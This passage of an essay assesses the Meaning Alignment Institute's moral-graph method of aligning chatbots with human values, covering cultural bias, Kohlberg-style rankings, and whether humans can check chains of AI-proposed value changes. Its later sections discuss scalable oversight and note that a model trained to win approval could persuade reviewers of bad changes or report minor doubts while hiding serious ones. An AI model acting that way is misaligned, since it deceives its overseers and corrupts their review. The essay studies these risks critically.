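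Her card includes little of this. It lists situations where religious beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. It doesn't mention the Bible or other people's feelings, and she hadn't mentioned loyalty or blessing. GPT-4 may have added those two feelings, or the software may have shown her another participant's card that it had classified as a match.

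The published card also omits her condition that it apply only to fellow Christians. When she insisted on this condition, the chatbot replied that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with every user. This was misleading, because the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to build a single model for people of every ideology and culture.

Her card lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", which puts more weight on conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success, because the card was less ideological than her first message and the winning value was less ideological still. But they told the language model to count a message as ideological if it passes strong judgment on other people's lives or aims to persuade. Anyone who believes that a commandment binds everyone is likely to do both, so for her, becoming less ideological partly meant giving up something her religion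 teaches.

Her own story is the best argument that the winning value clarified hers. She was already a Christian in college, but says she would have had an abortion anyway. She later took her faith more seriously, which she calls maturing. "Faith-anchored personal growth" arguably describes this better than the card she accepted.

But the participant also thinks that her own inclinations misled her and that the Bible shows her the right path. If a woman prays, searches her conscience and feels at peace with having an abortion, a chatbot that follows the winning value might help her act on that feeling, whereas the participant would want it to remind the woman of the commandment. The winning value is wiser for the participant only if it makes adherence unnecessary, and she would think adherence matters most in this situation. To her, the change looks like a replacement, though for a Christian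 who believes that God speaks through conscience, it could be a real clarification.

The survey after the trial doesn't show which description fits most believers, because Klingefjord and colleagues give no separate figure for those who put scripture above conscience.

Her conviction may also have changed before anyone voted on it. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes in a footnote that some rules have no underlying value, and that in those cases the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. If "Thou shalt not kill" is such a rule, the chatbot replaced it with a different concern.

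### An earlier ladder of moral outlooks

Psychologists have already argued at length about whether Lawrence Kohlberg's ranking of moral outlooks favored one culture. Kohlberg interviewed 84 adolescent boys about dilemmas such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife. He derived six stages of moral development from their reasons. Children start by avoiding punishment and seeking fair trades, then learn to live up to what their family and society expect. Some eventually reach the two "postconventional" stages, where they judge society by principles such as human rights.

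Kohlberg thought people move to a new stage when their old way of thinking can't make sense of a problem, much as a wisdom upgrade is supposed to correct an inadequate value. People also seemed to recognize the improvement. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011) recount in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* that children who heard arguments from a higher stage came to reject those from lower ones.

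The same review describes the evidence that made other psychologists suspicious. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed research on 27 cultural groups and found no postconventional reasoning in the eight that were traditional tribal or village societies. Buddhist monks in Ladakh, in northern India, scored lower than laypeople, and the researchers who tested them blamed the theory for not capturing the monks' principles of cooperation and nonviolence. In Taiwan, a participant's score could depend on whether he reasoned as a son or as a father.

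Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that the stages also favored men. In one of her examples, a boy named Jake is certain that Heinz should steal the drug, because life matters more than anything else. A girl named Amy considers what the wife's survival means to her husband, and thinks there may be no single right answer. Kohlberg's scheme would at best place Amy at a middle stage concerned with relationships. Gilligan thought Amy was reasoning from an ethic of care, which the scheme left out.

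Richard Shweder objected to Kohlberg's idea of what counts as moral. *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012) compares families in the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar with families in a university neighborhood of Chicago. Most Americans would see at worst a breach of custom if an eldest son got a haircut the day after his father died, but people in Bhubaneswar treated such breaches as moral wrongs. Shweder and his colleagues came to distinguish three ethics, based on autonomy, community and divinity. According to *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development*, the ethic of autonomy, which concerns harm, rights and justice, is the closest to Kohlberg's theory. The ethic of community concerns the duties that come with a person's role, and the ethic of divinity concerns the protection of what is sacred or pure.

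Much of Kohlberg's theory survived these objections. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, conclude that the order of the stages holds across cultures and that the first four appear in virtually all of them. Researchers have also found some principled reasoning in complex societies such as India, Japan and Taiwan. But the principles people reach at the highest stages vary more than Kohlberg thought. Indian participants, for example, appealed to the unity of all life, which is not part of his theory.

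The moral graph could have a similar weakness. People everywhere may agree that a father who stops humiliating his son has learned something, but disagree about whether curiosity, duty or piety should come next. Arrows near the bottom of the graph would then be more trustworthy than those near the top, but an AI system takes its guidance from the values at the top.

Snarey and Samuelson report that Kohlberg's current scoring system has no significant bias against women, and that a related test slightly favors them. However, they agree with Gilligan that the theory doesn't adequately represent care, which both sexes use. So a ranking can give two groups equal scores and still leave out something important. In the moral graph trial, Republicans endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for, even more strongly than Democrats did. This suggests that the process treated them fairly, but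 it doesn't show that the cards contain everything they believe.

The relevant divide may also be between richer and poorer people within a country. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a study in which people in Brazil and the United States judged someone who cleans a toilet with the national flag. Poorer participants in both countries thought this was morally wrong, while richer ones mostly did not. Klingefjord and colleagues did not match their sample to the population by income, though the institute hoped to test income levels later.

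### Is the direction more than local taste?

Some reasons to prefer conscience to obedience don't depend on being American. Kohlberg distinguished people who rely on authority for moral judgments from people who judge for themselves. His data include 26 students who had taken part in Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which a man in a lab coat told them to give an actor what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Among the students, 86% of those who judged for themselves refused to continue, and none of those who relied on authority did.

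With so few students, the exact percentages mean little, but the danger of obedience is real. Still, the participant behind "Religious Adherence" could reply that she obeys God, not an experimenter. The commandment she quoted would have been a strong reason to quit Milgram's experiment.

The political scientist Christian Welzel makes a broader argument in *Freedom Rising* (2013). He uses the World Values Survey, which repeatedly asks people in many countries about their beliefs, to measure what he calls emancipative values. People score high if they support equality between the sexes, want ordinary people to have a say, and accept divorce, abortion and homosexuality. They also score high if they value independence and imagination in children more than obedience, which is close to preferring curiosity to discipline.

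Welzel finds that these values have risen across very different cultures and are strongest where people are prosperous, educated and connected. He argues that this is because freedom becomes more useful as people gain the means to use it.

If Welzel is right, people elsewhere may also move in the direction of the arrows as their lives become more secure. But this explanation also limits where the arrows apply. A family that depends on its children's help with the harvest may still need discipline, and would not become wiser by copying a rich family that doesn't need it. A value can also spread without being an improvement, since powerful countries export their tastes along with their films and schoolbooks.

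In *The End of Progress* (2016), the philosopher Amy Allen describes how European thinkers saw history as a learning process in which modern Europe had advanced furthest, and how colonial powers used this story to present their rule as educating people who had fallen behind. She argues that philosophers such as Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth still base their standards on a similar story. She objects to treating our own way of life as proof that progress has already happened, but not to working for progress.

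Kohlberg's stages could also be read as a story of human progress. The psychologist Carolyn Edwards, who studied moral judgment in Kenya in the early 1970s, reported a suggestion that humanity had moved up the moral scale as its societies became more advanced. On that view, a Kenyan villager at a middle stage represents an earlier phase of human history.

An idea can serve an unjust cause and still be true. Colonial governments built hospitals, and that doesn't make medicine a mistake. But Allen's history is a good reason to be suspicious of a ranking when the people at the bottom had no say in it. The participant who submitted "Religious Adherence" could at least vote on other values, while a devout user in Lagos or Jakarta could not.

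Shweder (2009), in *Shouting at the Hebrews*, distinguishes "imperial liberals", who think that liberal ways of life are objectively better and should replace illiberal ones, from liberal pluralists like himself, who don't assume this. Even if the designers of the moral graph aren't imperial liberals, a chatbot that a company trained on the American graph and released worldwide could steer people away from illiberal ways of life.

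### The language model has a culture too

A language model conducts the interviews and writes the cards, contexts and stories, so recruiting participants in other countries would not be enough. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) reports that when an early language model processed texts expressing particular values, its output sometimes inverted or overwrote those values along predictable cultural lines. A card that condenses an interview could distort a participant's values in the same way.

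Later models have similar leanings. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that ChatGPT fits American norms well and adapts less effectively to others. Using local languages did not solve this in a study by Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), which compared a model's moral evaluations in several languages with population surveys. The model's answers varied by language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. They matched the surveys best in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries.

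Using a model from another country may not help much either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares models' answers with people's answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns and to 19 ethical questions from the World Values Survey. It reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

None of these studies tested the interviews or transition stories, and participants can correct cards that misrepresent them. But many will accept a card that is roughly right, and "Religious Adherence" shows that a correction can get lost.

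The cultural leaning of language models matters even more for the Meaning Alignment Institute's later work. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes generating synthetic data as the next step after the trial. The institute has also listed a large synthetic moral graph among its active projects. If a model supplies the values and judgments as well as the stories, no participant can object that a card has left out her God.

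### What an American sample can't show

Supporters can reply that most of these problems come from how the institute ran the trial, and that the method itself would allow other results. Values cards can express respect for authority. For example, some participants wanted ChatGPT to help people find someone with more wisdom and life experience, or see their life through the eyes of someone older. Contexts can also reflect differences between communities. For a context such as "when the user's faith puts scripture above conscience", the graph could add an arrow towards adherence and keep the one towards personal growth.

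The institute also argues that surveys exaggerate how much cultures disagree. The World Values Survey includes a question about whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but it doesn't record people's reasons for their answers. People who answer yes and people who answer no may both want wise elders and a sense of purpose. The argument is plausible for some disagreements, but less so for one about whether God forbids abortion, because one side cares about the belief itself.

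Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the process would work in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The institute planned a global run with 100 cases instead of three, and estimated that participants and computing would cost $50,000. It has not published results from a run outside the United States. The twelve-country study of wisdom is no substitute for such a run, because its participants compared people, not values.

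So the sample limits what the verdicts show but doesn't refute the method. The language model's leanings, however, would affect the results of running the method in any country.

### A fair test across cultures

A fair test should begin with places that differ in relevant ways. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. A score of 0 marks the weakest preference among 117 countries, and 1 marks the strongest:

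| Preference | United States | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Save the young | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Save people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's zero means that Japanese participants had the weakest preference of any country for saving more people, not that they were indifferent to how many die. On the first two measures, Mexico resembles the United States much more than China or Japan does, so agreement between Americans and Mexicans would be a weaker test. Because self-driving cars have little to do with faith or child-rearing, the researchers should also choose countries that differ in religion and income.

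Each country's participants would then build their own graph. Local interviewers could check the cards, and the software would have to keep any conditions participants attach to the cards. Local writers should produce some of the stories, so that one model's tendencies don't shape every comparison. Finally, participants in each country would judge the other countries' arrows, using stories that run in both directions.

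Suppose that Americans and Nigerians judge stories about religious adherence and personal growth. Two possible results are:

| Share who say the narrator became wiser | Shared verdict | Cultural verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, from adherence to growth | 75% | 75% |
| Nigerians, from adherence to growth | 70% | 30% |
| Americans, from growth to adherence | 15% | 15% |
| Nigerians, from growth to adherence | 20% | 65% |

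In the second case, pooling equal numbers of votes from both countries would give the arrow towards personal growth a majority of 52.5%. A "global" graph built by simple majority would contain the American verdict, although most Nigerians think the arrow should point the other way. The researchers should therefore publish results for each country before combining them.

They should also measure participants' moral outlooks, since a devout American may have more in common with a devout Nigerian than with a secular neighbor. *D3CODE* (2024) uses a 36-statement questionnaire that psychologists developed and validated across cultures. It measures how much someone cares about equality, rewards in proportion to merit, loyalty, authority, purity and avoiding harm. If people who care about authority and purity reject the arrow in every country, the disagreement depends more on moral outlook than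 on nationality.

Existing surveys offer another check. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) uses World Values Survey data from 55 countries to calculate how justifiable people in each country consider 19 behaviors, such as divorce and euthanasia. The survey also asks about abortion. If acceptance of the arrow towards personal growth closely follows approval of abortion across countries, participants are probably endorsing the conclusion they expect the narrator to reach.

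Even if people in different cultures agree, their verdict could come from shared films, schools and chatbots. The most informative participants would be believers in Nigeria and the United States who have lived by strict adherence. Researchers could have them talk with people who moved towards personal conscience and with people who moved back, then ask them to judge both stories again.

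## Could chains of endorsed changes reach values wiser than any person holds?

Even a global moral graph would contain only wisdom that people already have. Klingefjord and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, because the graph may do badly in situations where no human has become wise. AI systems already face some of these situations. A chatbot can talk with hundreds of millions of people, and no parent, doctor or priest has had to learn how to do that wisely.

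The researchers' solution is to let an AI system extend the graph. Suppose that, under the highest-ranking card on giving advice, a chatbot considers what suits the person asking. An AI proposes a new value, under which the chatbot also considers whether the same advice, given to millions of people, would make their lives more alike. The AI explains the change in a transition story, and people judge whether it is a gain in wisdom. Nobody held this value before because nobody needed it, but many people could understand the reason for it. If they accept it, the AI can build on it and propose another. After twenty rounds, the graph might contain values that nobody alive could have thought of, connected to present values by steps that people approved.

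In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute set three conditions for this to work:

- An AI must not be able to produce good-sounding moral reasoning for arbitrary changes.
- Humans must still be able to check the reasoning.
- A series of sound, checkable steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph.

The institute thinks that if all three conditions hold, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could develop its own morality in a way that people can inspect. The 2024 paper repeats the proposal without listing the conditions.

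### Extrapolating people or extending a graph

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on wiser wishes than ours by doing what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would model people to work out these extrapolated wishes, and act where they agree.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that this treats people as black boxes. If the AI did something shocking, nobody could trace it back to a particular value or find where the extrapolation went wrong. In a moral graph, every step has two cards, a context, and a record of votes.

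The two proposals also fail in opposite ways. In a slaveholding town in 1800, Yudkowsky's AI would predict what the slaveholders would want if they fully understood what enslaved people go through. It could reach abolition without their approval, but a mistake in its model of them could also lead to something terrible, and the townspeople could not tell which had happened. A chain of approved steps stays within what the town will accept, so it could stall for decades before abolition, the step that matters most.

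The moral graph's record also leaves out why an AI proposed one step rather than another, though it includes the reasons the AI gave for each step. If every round has two acceptable changes, twenty rounds allow about a million different sequences. By choosing which changes to propose, the AI would decide which values the chain reaches, even though reviewers approve each step.

### Can an AI argue for any change?

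Current models probably fail the first condition. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, each person's initial rating determined which way the chatbot argued. If someone rated an immoral event below 5 on a nine-point scale, the chatbot was instructed to raise the rating, and if someone rated it above 5, to lower it. The same model argued both sides, regardless of which had the stronger case.

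An AI that can argue for anything is a bigger problem when it makes many proposals. Suppose it proposes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are real improvements. Reviewers are good judges who accept 95% of the real improvements and only 5% of the others:

- 95 real improvements enter the graph.
- 45 of the 900 other changes enter it too.

Only 68% of the new arrows are then sound, even though the reviewers judged 95% of the proposals correctly. The share rises if the AI mostly proposes real improvements. It falls if developers train the AI to win approval, because the AI will learn which bad arguments reviewers tend to miss.

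People already think highly of AI moral reasoning. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, by Dillion and colleagues (2025), Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

This is weak evidence that the model reasons better than Appiah, because there were no known correct answers to check the advice against. Readers may rate advice highly because it is fluent, considerate and close to what they already believed. A columnist who tells a reader that she has wronged her sister may be right and still get a lower rating than a chatbot that presents both sides.

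The study also didn't test whether people can reject bad reasoning that an AI has made attractive, which reviewers of a moral graph have to do. Researchers could test this by taking good arguments for a change of values, planting a serious flaw in half of them, having a model polish the prose in all of them, and seeing how often readers notice the flaws. If readers rate the flawed arguments as highly as the sound ones, their approval can't keep bad reasoning out of the graph.

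### Is checking easier than reasoning?

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them to confirm the answer is quick. In its notes on wise AI, the Meaning Alignment Institute tentatively suggests that moral reasoning is also easier to check than to do.

The comparison to factoring works for some mistakes. If an AI says a new value keeps everything that mattered about honesty, a reviewer can look for those things on the new card. But multiplying two factors tests the whole answer, whereas a moral argument can leave out something that no reviewer thinks to look for. Suppose an AI argues that old people live better at home than in institutions, and proposes a value built around helping them stay there. Everything it says may be true, and a reviewer might still approve the value without thinking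 of the daughters who would have to give up their jobs to provide the care.

In a trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, participants accepted values that others had judged wiser than their own. The researchers take this to imply that weaker systems, or humans, can evaluate a stronger system's moral reasoning. But the other participants were ordinary Americans too, so the trial did not involve a stronger reasoner. It also measured whether people accept a verdict, whereas a reviewer's main task is to notice when a verdict is wrong.

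Experiments on questions with known answers are more informative. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about a text they could not read. Two copies of a stronger model, which could read it, argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

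This result supports showing reviewers rival stories, but it may not carry over to moral questions. The debaters' advantage was that they had the text and could quote from it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tried problems in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those problems, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. A superintelligence that proposes a new value would mostly have an advantage in reasoning rather than information, so reviewers could read its whole argument and might still fail to see what is wrong with it.

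Klingefjord and colleagues also suggest a ladder of judges, in which humans check a weak AI, which checks a stronger one. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to study whether a weaker AI can understand and endorse new moral values that a stronger one justifies, but an undated list of its projects shows the study as not yet funded. A ladder would extend human judgment only if the weaker AI catches the stronger one's mistakes. If both learned from the same texts, the weaker AI may share those mistakes and fail to notice them.

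Building AI systems that better recognize their own limits would also help reviewers. Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues, whose work on wise machines stresses this kind of metacognition, argue that AI systems are especially weak at it. A system with good metacognition could attach a note to its story about care at home, saying that it had not considered who would do the work. But a system trained to win approval could learn to report small doubts and leave out the serious one, so researchers would have to test whether its notes identify the real weaknesses.

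### How errors build up

Even good checking may not be good enough for a long chain. If each approved step has probability r of being sound, and the errors are independent, the probability that all n steps are sound is rⁿ:

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If each step in a chain of twenty is 95% reliable, there is about a 36% chance that the chain contains no mistake. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, reviewers would need each step to be about 99.7% reliable. The American trial had far too few votes to establish reliability close to that.

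A chain of changes can include a mistake and still lead to wiser values. Suppose every sound step adds one unit of wisdom and every unsound step takes one away. Twenty steps at 95% reliability would then gain 18 units on average, only two fewer than if every step were sound.

A mistake matters much more if it permanently removes a concern. Suppose the seventh step drops concern for people outside the conversation. Reviewers compare the eighth step with the seventh, where that concern is already missing, so nothing prompts them to ask about it. Every later step can be an improvement for the people still taken into account, and the final value may still be worse than the first.

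The errors are also unlikely to be independent. An AI that leans towards gentle values will do so in every round, and so will reviewers who share that leaning. This can make a flawless chain more likely than the table shows, because the mistakes cluster in some chains. In the extreme case, 95% of chains have no errors and the other 5% have an error in all twenty rounds. But the errors in those chains would all go in the same direction, and people would trust these chains because of the others' good record.

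### When every step looks better and the end looks worse

The third condition concerns chains in which reviewers make no obvious mistake. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have described such cases, known as spectrum arguments.

Suppose people could live for billions of years, and you face a mild headache lasting about a billion of them. You can exchange it for a somewhat worse headache that lasts half as long. This seems like a good trade, so you accept it, and you keep accepting similar offers for the same reason. After thirty trades, the pain lasts for only about a year, but it is the pain of torture. Most people would accept each trade, but most would also rather have the mild headache for a billion years than be tortured for one.

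The same thing could happen to a chatbot's values. Suppose it starts with a card about giving a few people its full attention. In each round, an AI proposes a value that reaches twice as many people and gives each of them slightly less:

| Round | People reached | What each person gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Patient help with their whole situation |
| 5 | 320 | One long conversation |
| 10 | 10,240 | Useful advice on one problem |
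| 15 | 327,680 | A quick tip |
| 20 | 10,485,760 | A friendly greeting |

A reviewer could sensibly approve any single round, because doubling the number of people seems worth a small loss of attention, and the new value arguably balances depth with reach. But greeting ten million people helps none of them, and few people would call the last value wiser than the first.

Rachels and Temkin conclude that "better than" is not transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Temkin thinks this happens because different considerations matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, duration determines which is worse, but when one is torture and the other a headache, intensity does. If this is right, passing votes along a chain, as PageRank does, isn't safe even if every participant judges every pair correctly.

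Other philosophers, including John Broome, hold that transitivity is part of what "better" means, so they have to say that one of the judgments is wrong. Perhaps a billion years of headache really is worse than a year of torture and we can't imagine it, or perhaps one of the trades is bad and we don't notice because the change is so small. Even if transitivity holds, the reviewers would have approved a bad step in good faith, and reading the steps more carefully wouldn't tell them which one it was.

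The moral graph has some protection because its definition of "wiser" requires the new value to make the old one unnecessary. A chatbot that gives quick tips still lacks the patience described in the first card, so a strict reviewer should stop the chain early. However, participants in the trial answered a looser question, and the later survey tested at most one step of a chain.

### Comparing the end with the start

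One safeguard is to show new reviewers the first and last cards without the steps between them. In the attention example, they would immediately see that something had gone wrong. Yudkowsky considered a similar check, a "Last Judge" who could veto the outcome of the extrapolation but not change it.

But people may also reject an outcome because it is wiser than their current values. A 13th-century bishop who believed that burning heretics saved souls would have been horrified by freedom of religion, though he might have accepted a smaller change, such as giving heretics more time to repent. Chains are meant to reach values that people would not accept in one jump, so letting people veto any such values would block moral progress along with the absurd results.

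It would be better to treat a rejection as a reason to search for where approval was lost. In a chain of twenty rounds, reviewers could compare the start with round 10, then with round 15 if they still approve or round 5 if they don't. Continuing this way, they would need at most five comparisons to find a point where approval turns into rejection, provided it turns only once. They could then ask which concern had become too weak by that point, and whether there was a good reason to let it go. For the bishop, that concern might be his fear for people's souls, which he could discuss. For the chatbot, it would be whether anyone still gets help.

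Reviewers could also list every concern on the first card and check in each round what has happened to it. This would catch a concern that vanishes at step seven, because reviewers would be comparing that step with the first card as well as with step six. Where a value can be tried out, people should live with it for a while before the AI builds on it. Twenty rounds would then take years, but they would supply evidence that no transition story contains.

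### Learning from nine centuries of text

History contains long, unplanned chains of changes in values. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to teach AI systems to follow and anticipate such changes. They worry that chatbots trained on present opinion will reinforce it in their users, and so make today's moral mistakes permanent.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, on that century's texts. These 18 models stand in for people of the past. The researchers converted each model's answers to 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews into 19 numbers, which can be compared across centuries.

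An AI system then passes through the centuries in order and learns from the preferences of each stand-in. It faces three tasks:

- **Follow:** match the values of the current century.
- **Predict:** resemble the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** influence the stand-in, which also learns from the AI's replies, and bring it closer to later values.

Qiu and colleagues compared systems that just keep up with each century with systems that continue the trend into the future. They used two standard ways of training a model on preferences, RLHF and DPO. The best scores on the harder tasks were:

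| Task and training method | Keeping up | Continuing the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, RLHF | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| Predict, DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Coevolve, RLHF | 38.6 | Failed |
| Coevolve, DPO | 36.7 | 39.0 |

A system that made no predictions scored highest on the prediction task. On the coevolution task, both extrapolation methods damaged the model so badly when used with RLHF that it could no longer follow instructions. Simple extrapolation usually did worse than a more sophisticated version when both used RLHF, but not when both used DPO on the prediction task. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory", and there are only nine time steps to learn from.

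The stand-ins are also doubtful evidence. Llama 3 was trained on a large part of the modern internet before the researchers gave it any medieval texts, so its 13th-century version already contained information about later centuries. The researchers find that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but the prediction task in *ProgressGym* rewards a system for matching whatever values came later. If slavery returned in the 22nd century, a system that predicted this would score well. *ProgressGym* can therefore test whether an AI anticipates changes in values, but someone else has to judge whether those changes are improvements.

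The coevolution task captures a danger that the three conditions leave out. Reviewers who talk to AI systems every day will get some of their values from those systems. By the twentieth round, they may approve a step because the AI's earlier answers have made it seem natural. Edelman and colleagues warn that after long conversations, it is hard to distinguish what people would have said on their own from suggestions they merely accepted. A chain would need some reviewers who had not seen its earlier steps, and preferably some who rarely use the AI that proposes the steps.

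### What became of the larger graph

The best evidence about chains would come from a bigger graph and a model trained on it. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were training a model on "a new, larger moral graph" and would soon know whether people liked using the model.

Part of this plan led to *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a small model based on Llama 3.1 that the Meaning Alignment Institute published with its training data and code. To create the data, the institute used a chain of prompts to identify what would be important to attend to in the situation behind each difficult question, and then to generate a reply. The model marks the parts of its answers that draw on a particular consideration, so users can see which values it is supposedly using.

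But this is not the test announced in the paper. The model's description mentions synthetic conversations but no moral graph, and it says there is no accompanying paper. Nobody voted on whether one of the model's values was wiser than another. The follow-up project was also supposed to produce a paper, but in the final report on its funding page, Klingefjord wrote only that the money came from other sources and directed readers to the institute's newsletter.

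Apparently no one has published a larger graph built from people's judgments. The larger graph on the Meaning Alignment Institute's project list is the synthetic one, and none of the posts the institute lists up to February 2026 announces one built from people's judgments. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues used the trial with 500 Americans as their example of the method.

The Meaning Alignment Institute has since turned to the character of AI systems. Its *Model Integrity and Character* (2026) praises Anthropic for giving its model Claude a detailed description of a character to be true to, instead of a long list of rules. It concedes that an AI can be perfectly consistent with its character without being good. It also criticizes Anthropic's document for lacking a formal account of how values relate to one another or how anyone should revise them. The moral graph was supposed to provide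 such an account, but the institute has not yet shown that the graph works for even a two-step chain.
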